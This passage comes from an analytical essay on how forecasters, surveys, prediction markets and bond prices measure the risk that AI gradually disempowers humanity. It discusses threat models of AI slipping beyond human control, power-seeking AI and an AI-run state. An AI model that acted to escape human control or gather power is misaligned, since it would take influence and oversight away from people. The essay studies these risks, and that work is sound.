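Defenders of the hypothesis can reasonably reply that resistance depends on leverage that AI would take away. Hollywood studios agreed to limits on AI in 2023, when they still needed human writers. The machine-breakers had less leverage, and Jedlička acknowledges that their direct impact was often short-lived. Strikes may therefore work well today and badly in twenty years. If so, a lot depends on whether people resist early enough.

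People may also fail to notice what they are losing. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that culture shapes what people want, so if AI gradually changes the culture, people will experience this as a change in their own tastes and see nothing to resist. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that each government decision that bypasses people leaves them with less expertise to challenge the next one, until they still have the vote and formal authority but no real power. Both arguments are hard to test. For example, if citizens' contentment counts as evidence that AI has changed their tastes, no opinion poll could count against the first argument.

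Differences between countries may not offer much protection either. A country that restricts AI could fall behind its rivals and drop the restrictions. The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) ranked this kind of competition among the five most severe AI risks.

Jedlička's critique makes a stronger case against a smooth decline than against disempowerment itself. Jedlička gives no probabilities and accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly breaks out, and that people might still lose control permanently. Hungary's voters removed Orbán after 16 years of institutional decay, but they could only because elections still decided who governed.

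If Jedlička is right about conflict, some of the danger should be easier to forecast, because riots and wars have dates and casualties, but gradual disempowerment that stayed peaceful would still be hard to detect.

### Forecasts that count deaths

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts.

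| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical work. Each row assumes its scenario happens, so an overall forecast also depends on how likely each scenario is. An expert who agreed with both medians and thought the two scenarios equally likely, with nothing in between, would put the risk by 2100 at 6%.

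The rapid-progress forecasts imply a yearly risk of about 0.2% until 2050 and about 0.1% after that. If the risk stayed at 0.2%, the total by 2100 would be about 14% instead of 10%. The experts may expect the danger to pass once society has adapted to AI. They may also have anchored on the earlier dates, as most of Tetlock's forecasters seem to have done with nuclear weapons and borders. (Medians can't settle this, since the median forecasts for different dates may come from different people.)

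The 2022 tournament on existential risk used the same threshold for a catastrophe, 10% of humanity. AI experts gave a median of 12% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, and superforecasters gave about 2%. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The 2026 experts' figures are no higher, but this doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the two groups were different people and the 2026 forecasts assumed a particular speed of progress.

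Participants in the 2022 tournament discussed their forecasts for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. Neither side changed the other's mind much, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The people most convinced of the danger from AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. They also overestimated other people's long-run forecasts.

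Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that supported what they already believed, and felt freer to do so when nobody could check their forecasts for decades. But unbiased people could also give low short-run forecasts and high long-run ones. Someone who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s, or a risk that builds up slowly, should give a low probability for 2030 and a high one for 2100. The mistake about other people's forecasts is better evidence of bias, because the researchers could check it. The sceptics didn't change their minds either, so they may have been just as attached to their views.

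Forecasts depend heavily on the threshold chosen. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Some forecasters expected warning events to prompt protective laws before a disaster killed 10% of humanity. The median expert and superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. So these forecasters expect some of the pushback that Jedlička describes, but in response to visible dangers, and a slow loss of influence might never produce a warning event.

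None of the questions about deaths would measure a peaceful loss of influence. Suppose that by 2100 people everywhere are like the citizens of the imaginary country, richer but with almost no leverage. Every question about mass deaths or extinction would resolve as "no". A forecaster who had put the risk of AI catastrophe at 1% would score better than one who had said 10%, even if the second had been worried about this outcome.

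The tests that leading AI companies run also typically leave out gradual loss of control. They cover weapons of mass destruction, hacking and sudden loss of control, which *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats as a separate risk from the gradual kind.

### Forecasts of authoritarian rule

Political questions come closer to measuring influence. The 2026 panel also forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index would classify as authoritarian by 2040. Two of them, China and Russia, are classified that way today. The median expert and the median superforecaster expected the number to stay about the same. But the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the other eight (the United States, Germany, Japan, Britain, India, France, Italy and Canada)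 would become authoritarian too, and a 5% chance that three or more would.

This is a striking forecast, since all eight are democracies now. But the question would miss a slow decline like Hungary's. "Authoritarian" is the lowest of the index's four categories. In the 2024 edition, after 14 years of Orbán's rule, Hungary was still a "flawed democracy", the second-highest category, and Turkey was in the third. A large democracy could decline as far as either without changing the answer.

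Authoritarian rule is also different from disempowerment by AI. A dictator who uses AI to control a country has gained influence, even though everyone else has lost it. In the scenario *Policy myopia* describes, by contrast, elections continue and the country might keep its score on a democracy index.

Saeri and colleagues asked experts about the concentration of power more broadly in a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. In late 2025, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI-driven "power centralization" by 2030 at 18%, with a margin of error from 12% to 25%. They still put it at 11% if governments and companies take cost-effective precautions. One expert explained that the organizations developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which makes the process hard to reverse.

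These figures are much higher than the forecasts of mass deaths, partly because the threshold is lower. Harm counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". An expert who answered 18% might have been thinking mainly about financial losses. One large company's shareholders can lose $100 billion in a bad year, while a worldwide authoritarian lock-in could harm billions of people for generations. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that lock-in might belong in the same category as 100 million deaths instead of one million. On the full scale, published by MIT FutureTech, the breakdown of democratic institutions and an authoritarian takeover count only as "severe", one level below catastrophic.

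The 18% therefore shows that experts take the concentration of power seriously, but it can't be used as the probability that people will lose their influence.

### Questions that mention disempowerment

In 2023, AI Impacts ran the best-known survey of AI researchers, asking 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals about the future of AI. Many of them estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the human species. Half of these said 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which criticizes the question's framing.

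The question combines extinction and disempowerment, so the answers don't show how likely researchers think disempowerment is on its own. A researcher who thinks extinction has a 4.9% chance and disempowerment a 0.1% chance would answer 5%, and so would one who believes the reverse. The word "similarly" may also have led people to imagine something close to extinction, which would exclude a world where people live comfortably but have no say.

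Small changes in wording also changed the answers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median was 5% for three of the four versions of the question and 10% for the fourth, which asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI. That is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so its probability can't be higher than the total. Different people answered each version, and mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. If one phrase can double the median, a difference between 5% and 10% in two separate surveys means little.

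A newer survey asked about control separately from deaths. The Institute for Security and Technology ran it in partnership with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and surveyed 111 national security experts between 30 April and 15 July 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* reports that 33% of them expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it. Asked about deaths, 40% thought there was at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10 million people by 2050.

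The 33% is the share of experts who expected the event, so it isn't comparable with a median probability. If a third of them thought the event 60% likely and the rest thought it 2% likely, the median would be 2%. The event's wording could also describe a single rogue program that nobody can delete from the internet, while people still run everything else. Even so, this is one of the few recent surveys in which a peaceful but irreversible loss of control would count.

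Writing a better question is difficult. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes two conditions for permanent disempowerment. People must have lost meaningful influence over where civilization is heading, and have no realistic way to get it back. Delegating a task doesn't meet these conditions if people can still change the rules. A city that lets AI run its traffic lights has lost little control if the council can switch the system off next week, but more if nobody remembers how to run the lights without it.

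The first condition requires a judgment about which kinds of influence matter and whose influence counts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but two reasonable people could give the same society very different scores. The second condition can't be settled by any fixed date, because people who seem powerless in 2060 might regain influence by 2080. A forecasting platform would have to ask about a weaker condition, such as a loss of influence that has lasted ten years.

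### Administrative disempowerment

The Forecasting Research Institute avoided these problems by listing concrete events. As part of an earlier study, it wrote a question about "administrative disempowerment" that would resolve as "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems in any country did at least one of these things:

- froze assets belonging to at least 1% of the population, or worth at least 0.5% of GDP, for over a year
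- prevented at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election
- restricted the movement of more than 3% of residents for at least three months
- limited internet access for more than 10% of the population for at least three months
- legally restricted more than 5% of citizens' access to certain housing or jobs for at least a year

In a country of 10 million people, this question would resolve as "yes" if AI froze the bank accounts of 100,000 of them for thirteen months, even if nobody died.

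Metaculus published the question *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* in August 2024 as part of *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series whose main question is whether AI will reduce the human population to below 5,000 by 2100. On 22 January 2025, the forecast was 7.9%, with a range from 3% to 23%, from only 16 forecasters. In December 2025, the price was 34% in a market of the same name on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money. That market had only about five traders and 65 units of play money.

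The gap between 7.9% and 34% isn't evidence that opinion changed during those eleven months or that the two communities disagree, because one person with a few spare units of play money can set the price in so small a market. The Metaculus figure is somewhat more reliable because it combines more people's views, though the 16 forecasters who chose to answer an obscure question may not be typical of the site's users.

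Even a precise forecast would be little help in judging the risk of gradual disempowerment, because the five events are all visible acts of exclusion. In the imaginary country, total wages fall by half, yet citizens keep their bank accounts, votes and internet access. Losing a job to a cheaper AI is also not a legal restriction on employment. But the question might resolve "yes" if a government used AI to cut off a rebellious province's internet for three months, although this would be an old form of repression with new tools. The 2030 deadline also leaves little time for a slow process.

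Other questions on Manifold have similar problems. One, *Impact of AI has significantly, and discontinuously, increased the concentration of power or wealth*, stood at 50% for 2027 and 69% for 2030, apparently with a single trader. Its creator will decide the answer by looking at wealth gaps, the distribution of power and media coverage. The word "discontinuously" excludes gradual change, and the creator specifies that slightly richer billionaires and slightly more surveillance would not be enough. The answer could therefore be "no" every year even if power became slightly more concentrated each year for thirty years.

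On another Manifold question, about four traders had put a 73% chance on major institutions describing human workers as "uncompetitive" with AI in at least one field by the end of 2040. This question has the opposite fault of being too easy to satisfy. A few official reports about a single occupation might be enough for a "yes", even if people were still essential everywhere else.

Forecasters can more easily track the first step of the hypothesis, in which the economy stops needing human workers. The median forecasts in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* are that total US employment will rise 1% by 2027, but fall 0.5% by 2030 and 4% by 2035. A 4% fall would mean about 6 million fewer jobs, roughly the loss in a serious recession, but the great majority of American workers would still be employed. If these forecasts are right, people probably won't lose most of their economic leverage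 by 2035.

However, employment is an imperfect measure of workers' leverage. Their leverage in a pay dispute depends on whether the employer could replace them, and that can change years before any of them lose their jobs. If a law firm could switch to AI next month, its junior lawyers are in a weak position to bargain, even if the firm has not dismissed any of them.

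## What bond prices can and cannot reveal about AI risk

Forecasts from sixteen Metaculus users and a few traders with play money are weak evidence. Some economists look to the bond market for a better estimate of AI's effects, because investors in US government bonds have trillions of dollars at stake and lend for up to thirty years.

### Why AI should affect interest rates

Someone who buys a bond gives up spending now in order to spend more later. The interest they want depends on whether they expect to be alive later and how much they will need the money. Economists often summarize this in a simple rule:

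r = ρ + δ + γg

Here *r* is the real interest rate (the interest rate minus inflation), *ρ* is impatience, *δ* is the yearly chance of human extinction, *g* is the yearly growth in people's consumption, and *γ* measures how much people dislike being poor in some years and rich in others.

If impatience is 1%, γ is 1, consumption grows by 2% a year and nobody expects extinction, the real rate is 3%. If people come to expect a 1% chance of extinction each year, the rate rises to 4%, because lenders want compensation for the chance that nobody will be alive to spend the repayment. If they instead expect growth to jump to 30% a year, the rate rises to 31%, because people who expect to be far richer soon have little reason to save.

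Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this rule to AI in an online post in January 2023. They argued that "transformative" AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, should raise real rates whether it brought explosive growth or extinction. Yet rates were low. Thirty-year US bonds paid 1.6% after inflation at the end of 2022, and in 2021 Britain had sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4%. Either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely for decades, or they were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could profit.

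The link between growth and interest rates has some support. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023, latest version June 2026), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used inflation-linked bonds and surveys of forecasters covering 89 countries, and found that real rates tend to be higher when forecasters expect faster growth. There is only indirect evidence that extinction risk also affects rates. For example, people in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their life expectancy.

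A serious risk of extinction would raise interest rates only slightly. Suppose the real rate would otherwise be 3%, and a bond that pays out in thirty years is worthless if humanity has died out by then. A 10% chance of extinction within those thirty years cuts the bond's price by 10%, which raises its annual yield by less than half a percentage point.

| Chance of extinction within thirty years | Thirty-year real rate |
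|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 26% (1% a year) | 4.0% |
| 50% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 11.2% |

A chance of explosive growth would have a similar effect, because the payment would be worth little to someone who had become vastly richer. The low rates of 2022 were therefore good evidence that investors weren't confident of transformative AI within a few decades, but they didn't rule out that investors saw a 5% or 10% chance of it. Thirty-year real rates rose by more than 1.6 percentage points between March and December 2022 as the Federal Reserve fought inflation, so an extra 0.2 or 0.4 points for AI would be impossible to pick out.

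The rule also leaves out uncertainty, which makes people save more and so lowers rates. For the same reason, a disaster that leaves survivors can lower rates, as Chow and colleagues acknowledge, even though extinction would raise them. The AI catastrophe in the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys, which kills a tenth of humanity, could therefore raise or lower rates.

### Bond yields around new AI models

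In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied changes in bond yields instead of their level. Their July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors thought better AI meant explosive growth or extinction, an impressive new model should have pushed yields up.

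Instead, yields fell. The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points for some long-term bonds, and yields were still lower six weeks after a model's release. The fall typically began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers had already seen some of the models.

Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases by how the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved around the time of each one. The forecast moved earlier for 17 releases and later for the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17, with no significant change around the other 13.

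They used two main tests to check whether this could be chance. One compared the real release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. The other kept the dates in order but shifted the yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. The table gives the probability of a result at least as extreme if releases had no effect on yields, corrected for the number of different bonds tested.

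| Test | All releases, 15 days either side | All releases, 30 days either side | "Faster" releases, 15 days | "Faster" releases, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dates | 3.9% | 13.2% | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| Shifted yields | 8.0% | 15.0% | 3.0% | 12.0% |

The evidence is fairly strong for the "faster" releases over the shorter period and weaker elsewhere. The result doesn't depend on any single release, though it can lose statistical significance if two or three particular releases are left out. Neither the S&P 500 nor the share price of Nvidia, which makes chips for several AI companies, reacted clearly to the releases. This is more puzzling, because if a new model changed investors' views of AI enough to move government bonds, one might expect Nvidia's shares to move too.

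### What could make yields fall

Andrews and Farboodi used a model much like the simple rule to work out what investors would have to believe. With γ at 2, the average release would have lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome here means either extinction or an economy so abundant that money no longer matters.

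These changes add up to an implausibly large total. Over 30 releases, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 percentage points, so it must have started at 2.93% or more, unless other news kept pushing it back up. A yearly chance of 2.93% means a 59% chance over thirty years. Few investors can have believed that in 2022, before most of them had heard of ChatGPT. Andrews and Farboodi call the model's assumptions restrictive and consider other explanations.

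One possible explanation for lower bond yields is that AI makes the rich richer, and rich people save more of their income. Some of those savings go into safe bonds, which pushes prices up and yields down. This could happen even if investors expected AI to speed up growth.

Another possible explanation is that faster growth would raise tax revenue and make the US government more likely to repay its debts. But the price of insurance against a US default hardly changed around the releases, which counts against this.

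The bond manager PIMCO adds a third possibility, that people who fear losing their jobs to AI save more as a precaution. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* measured how the real interest rate that investors expected for a five-year period starting five years later moved on 43 days when companies released major models. The rate fell by about one percentage point in total on those days but rose by about one point over the whole period since January 2023, so it must have risen by about two points on the other days.

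None of these explanations accounts for yields falling after "faster" releases but not rising after "slower" ones. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the "slower" releases weren't really bad news. On another Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 points around them, compared with 1.3 points around the "faster" releases.

### The opposite result for open models

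Nearly all the models in Andrews and Farboodi's study were closed, meaning the company kept control of them. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. The sample had 24 closed models and 23 open ones.

Yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed releases, as in the earlier study, but rose by about 0.1 points around open ones. The combined effect was close to zero. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later.

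Open and closed models use much the same underlying technology, so investors may have been reacting to who would benefit. A closed model may mainly enrich one company's shareholders, while an open one could spread the gains more widely or lead many firms to borrow and invest. But open models also tended to be less advanced. Both studies also rely on a few dozen releases, many so close together in 2025 that the periods around them overlap, so either pattern could be a coincidence.

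### The rise in yields in 2026

Long-term yields rose sharply in 2026. By early October, the yield on ten-year US Treasuries was 5.34%, the highest since 2002, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). By 1 December it had fallen to 4.98%, according to Dow Jones' *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026).

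AI seems to explain only a small part of this rise, although the rise might look like the one Chow and colleagues had predicted. Analysts at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of it to AI, and about 70% of that fifth to hopes of higher productivity, so on their figures expectations of faster growth from AI explain about 14% of the rise. Inflation and government deficits mattered more.

ING attributed another quarter of AI's share to borrowing by technology companies. *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reports that companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025. When more bonds are for sale, sellers have to offer more interest, so yields can rise even if nobody has changed their mind about what AI will do to growth or human survival. The US government's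 deficit was far larger than this borrowing, at about $1.9 trillion. PIMCO's *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield* argues that the rise in yields after February mainly reflected changing expectations of policy.

The rise in yields is consistent with Andrews and Farboodi, whose data end in 2025. Yields can fall slightly around each new model's release while other factors raise them the rest of the time.

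### Whose consumption sets the price

Even if economists could isolate AI's effect on yields, that effect wouldn't show whether people were losing influence. The simple rule has terms for impatience, extinction and consumption, but none for power. It also applies to the people who trade bonds, who may not be the people losing influence.

The table applies the rule with impatience at 1%, γ at 1 and no risk of extinction. Most people lose their influence in every case except the first.

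| What happens | Consumption growth expected by bond buyers | Real rate |
|---|---|---|
| People keep their influence | 2% | 3% |
| People lose influence, but government payments keep their spending growing | 2% | 3% |
| Asset owners get rich fast and dominate the bond market | 6% | 7% |
| Asset owners buy shares, while worried workers save in bonds | −1% | 0% |

In the second case, the interest rate is the same as if nothing had gone wrong. In the third, an analyst would see the rate rise and correctly forecast a boom, but learn nothing about the people left out of it. In the fourth, the rate falls, and the analyst might conclude that AI had disappointed.

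The fourth case resembles a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which AI enriches people who own risky assets, while the buyers of safe bonds may see their own consumption fall. According to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate in this model drops almost to zero even though economic growth rises from 2% to 11%. In Maresca's earlier model, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people who are wealthier when the technology arrives control more of the automated labour, and interest rates instead rise substantially beforehand. AI shifts income away from workers in both models, so predicting that shift isn't enough to predict which way rates will move.

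Chow and colleagues thought inequality would weaken their argument only slightly. They reason that asset prices roughly reflect an average of investors' expectations weighted by wealth, so if a small elite becomes extremely rich, its members will largely determine the interest rate. This is a reasonable defence of using interest rates to forecast when transformative AI will arrive, but the elite's influence on rates is a serious problem for using them to forecast disempowerment.

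As people lose their wealth, their prospects count for less in the price of bonds. Suppose asset owners hold 70% of a country's wealth and expect their consumption to grow by 6% a year, while everyone else expects no growth. The average expected growth rate, weighted by wealth, is 4.2%. If the owners' share of wealth rises to 95%, the average rises to 5.7%, although neither group's expectations have changed.

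Workers' share of income may already affect interest rates. The economist Dario Perkins, in an analysis described by the Reuters columnist Dolan, found that estimates of the long-run real interest rate have closely followed the share of US output that goes to wages. Perkins concludes that yields probably won't stay high unless that share recovers. This is only a correlation, but if it holds, a steady loss of workers' bargaining power would lower yields, as in the fourth case.

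An investor who foresaw all this would still have little reason to sell. The bonds could pay in full, as Hungary's did while its courts were losing their independence, and a bet against the market might take decades to pay off.

Bond prices might give a warning if investors came to agree with Kulveit and colleagues that the wealthy will eventually lose control too. Bondholders who thought an AI-run state might stop honouring its debts would demand more interest, as they would if they thought extinction was likely. But people without assets could have lost their influence years before then.

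## Which errors are likely to carry over to AI disempowerment

Forecasters of AI disempowerment have to rely mainly on judgment, because bond prices contain so little information about who holds power. Home buyers, investors, scientific panels and tournament forecasters have all misjudged slow risks, for different reasons and not always in the same direction. An error people make about coastal homes will carry over to forecasts of AI disempowerment only if the conditions that cause it are also present in the AI case.

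### Floods, political decay and AI compared

| Feature | Flood exposure | Political decay | AI disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Exposure builds over decades, but the water can arrive overnight | About two years to more than a decade in recent cases | Unknown, with guesses from a few years to several centuries |
| Base rates | A century of records on some rivers | Many past declines and some recoveries | Only loose historical parallels |
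| Measurability | Good (water depth, repair bills) | Fair (expert ratings, specific events) | Poor (no agreed measure of human influence) |
| Who bears the loss | Mainly the owner, with help from insurers and taxpayers | Citizens, far more than creditors | People who live by their work, and perhaps later everyone |
| Reversibility | Owners can usually rebuild or move | Voters sometimes reverse it | Disputed, and possibly none |
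| Public attention | Rises after a big storm, even a distant one | Opposition parties and journalists raise the alarm | High for AI in general, low for loss of influence |

The speed of disempowerment matters most, because it determines which errors apply. A commenter on Kulveit's essay *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* pointed out that "gradual" suggests many decades, while AI progress could compress the process into a few years or even months. The investors DellaVigna and Pollet studied seemed to price in demand up to about four years ahead. Such short horizons would matter a great deal if people lost their influence over fifty years, but hardly at all if they lost it within four, when the main danger would be reacting too slowly to clear evidence.

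Forecasters looking for a base rate have to choose a parallel. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a "token tax" on AI, compares an automated economy with oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments rely on oil revenue and so have less reason to look after their citizens. It describes most people in these countries as living in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia, where many citizens are well off but have little political say. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. These cases suggest that how citizens fare depends both on how much their government needs them and on the institutions the country had before oil.

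In a different parallel, Duvenaud told Wiblin that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections when the Industrial Revolution began, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. Kings who once held absolute power became figureheads. These examples show that a group can start with wealth and power and still lose control. But both groups lost out to other humans over many generations, so we can't infer from them how fast AI could displace people.

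AI disempowerment is also harder to measure than political decay. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity as a whole has no central authority and no explicit goals, so it is unclear what losing control would mean. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a gap equal to AI's capabilities minus people's ability to control them, but acknowledges that neither quantity has an agreed unit.

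Democracy is also a vague concept, but forecasters have broken it into smaller questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* describes 153 questions about the United States, such as whether a party will keep an opponent off the ballot in a state election in 2026. On that question, 86 forecasters put the chance at 3.5%. Only 16 had answered Metaculus's question about administrative disempowerment by AI.

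Even the starting level of human control is uncertain. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment* notes that a majority of citizens in a liberal democracy already can't reliably make a company switch off a data centre. A forecaster who assumes that people used to be fully in control will overestimate how much control they have lost.

### When each error applies

| Error | Condition that produces it | Does it hold for AI disempowerment? | Likely effect |
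|---|---|---|---|
| Weak compounding | People stretch a short-range estimate by intuition | Partly, though forecasters do allow for more risk later | Forecasts too low |
| Straightened growth | The harm grows by a percentage, but people picture a straight line | Yes, if AI replaces people at a compounding rate | Forecasts too low |
| Shifting baselines | People compare the present with the recent past | Yes, especially in culture | Too little attention |
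| Short horizons | Rewards come long before the outcome | Yes, unless the process takes only a few years | Too little attention, and prices that ignore the risk |
| Missing resolution criteria | Nobody can agree on what would count | Yes | Few forecasts, with errors in either direction |
| Consensus caution | A panel has to agree on a figure, or leaves out what it can't quantify | Partly, since surveys don't require agreement but their medians hide minorities | Extreme outcomes get too little weight |

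Shifting baselines could be a bigger problem for AI than for the weather. The people in Moore and colleagues' study stopped remarking on unusual heat, but thermometers had recorded the old climate. *Memetic Capture* argues that AI could change people's tastes so gradually that they never feel a loss, and in that case there would be no comparable record of what they used to want. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a similar risk in armed forces, where small reductions in human control might go unnoticed until commanders had given up their authority.

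Because the risk is diffuse, experts may also miss the parts of it that fall between their fields. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit describes a pattern from many conversations. If people are told that workers may lose their economic power, they reply that the state will redistribute income. If they are told that the state may stop needing its citizens, they reply that culture and democratic institutions will restrain it. If they are told that culture may drift too, they look to the economy or the government for a solution.

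Each reply is reasonable, but together they depend on the safeguards failing independently. Suppose the economy, the state and culture each have a 20% chance of failing to protect people's influence. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If they always fail together because AI has made people unnecessary, the chance is 20%. Harms from AI could also make each other worse, as both Kasirzadeh and Bales (2025, *A polycrisis threat model for AI*) argue. A panel that assessed each harm separately and added up the results would underestimate the total.

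### If the risk grows each year

Suppose the chance that people permanently lose their influence is 0.5% in the first year. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured this risk. The table shows the cumulative risk if the yearly chance stays at 0.5%, rises by 0.05 percentage points a year, or grows by 10% a year.

| After | Constant | Straight line | Growing by 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
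| 5 years | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10 years | 4.9% | 7.0% | 7.7% |
| 15 years | 7.2% | 12.0% | 14.8% |
| 20 years | 9.5% | 17.8% | 25.1% |
| 25 years | 11.8% | 24.2% | 39.3% |

After five years the columns are nearly the same, so the early years would hardly help a forecaster choose between them. If the risk is growing by 10% a year, a forecaster who anchors on the early years will expect about 12% over 25 years, when the true figure is about 39%. Someone who notices the growth but treats it as linear will still miss more than a third of the risk.

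If people instead get better at controlling AI and the yearly chance falls by 10% each year, the total chance over 25 years is only about 4.5%, and the forecaster who assumes a constant rate is far too pessimistic.

In the interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud says that the early years will probably look good for most people, because goods and services will get cheaper and better. He expects the danger to come later, once the machine economy has doubled so many times that land or energy becomes scarce and people have to compete with machines for it.

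Forecasters seem to allow for rising risk, at least when asked about deaths. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the 2022 tournament's median probabilities that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by each of three dates. The last three columns show the yearly risk these forecasts imply.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Yearly risk to 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
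|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.001% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0.15% |

If the experts had assumed that the yearly risk they expected before 2030 would stay the same, they would have forecast about 3% by 2100 instead of 12%. Anchoring on the first few years therefore can't explain much of either group's forecast. The implied yearly risk does fall after 2050, as it did in the 2026 survey, but anchoring is only one possible reason.

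### Errors that push forecasts up

Specialists have a reason to stress the risks they study, and people who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to become specialists in it. Duvenaud puts the chance that the world will lose much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70–80%, several times the tournament experts' figure for mass deaths, though the two figures measure different things. Duvenaud also thinks a faster loss of control will probably interrupt the gradual process. An incentive to exaggerate doesn't prove that specialists do so, and Tetlock's nuclear experts overestimated the risk less than other forecasters did.

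Readers may also mistake a vivid scenario for a forecast. Bales deliberately leaves out the benefits of AI and compares this with NASA engineers listing the ways a mission could fail, which is useful to engineers but doesn't show how likely failure is. A story also tends to feel more convincing as it gets longer and more detailed, although each extra step makes it less likely. Hadshar cites an estimate by Carlsmith that breaks a disaster from power-seeking AI into four steps, with probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40% and 65%. Three of the four are more likely than not, yet the chance of all four is about 14%. However, people could lose their influence by several routes, which would make the total risk higher than the risk from any one story. Keeping their influence might also require many things to go right, which would make that outcome less likely too.

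Forecasters may also overreact to weak signals, as Massey and Wu's players did in stable conditions. News that a law firm has dismissed its junior staff, or that a minister used a chatbot to draft a speech, is weak evidence that people in general are losing influence, but forecasters who follow every such story may think they see a trend.

Forecasters won't face embarrassment if their predictions for 2100 turn out to be wrong. This applies to sceptics too, but it may help explain why Karger and colleagues found that the most worried people made extreme forecasts only for the long run.

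These upward errors affect different people from the downward ones. Specialists and their readers see the detailed scenarios and follow the news closely, so their forecasts are more likely to be too high. Investors and officials are more likely to underestimate the risk through inattention, because they have little reason to think about the subject. Averaging the two groups' forecasts wouldn't necessarily give the right answer.

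### Doubt or neglect?

A forecaster can also study the mechanism, find it unconvincing, and give a low probability without making any of these mistakes. Jedlička's objection that people would strike, riot or vote against their own displacement is a good reason for doubt.

Kulveit argues in an essay that people neglect the risk of AI disempowerment. The essay describes intelligent people who "flinch" from the argument more than they disagree with it, and turn to more familiar AI risks or to a technical detail. Kulveit also argues that AI companies and safety researchers have built their plans and careers around other dangers. Kulveit calls this a subjective account, and readers offered simpler explanations. One reader said that most people hear a short summary, think it is wrong and don't trust the source enough to read on. Another thought the threat seemed vaguer than other AI risks and harder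 to act on.

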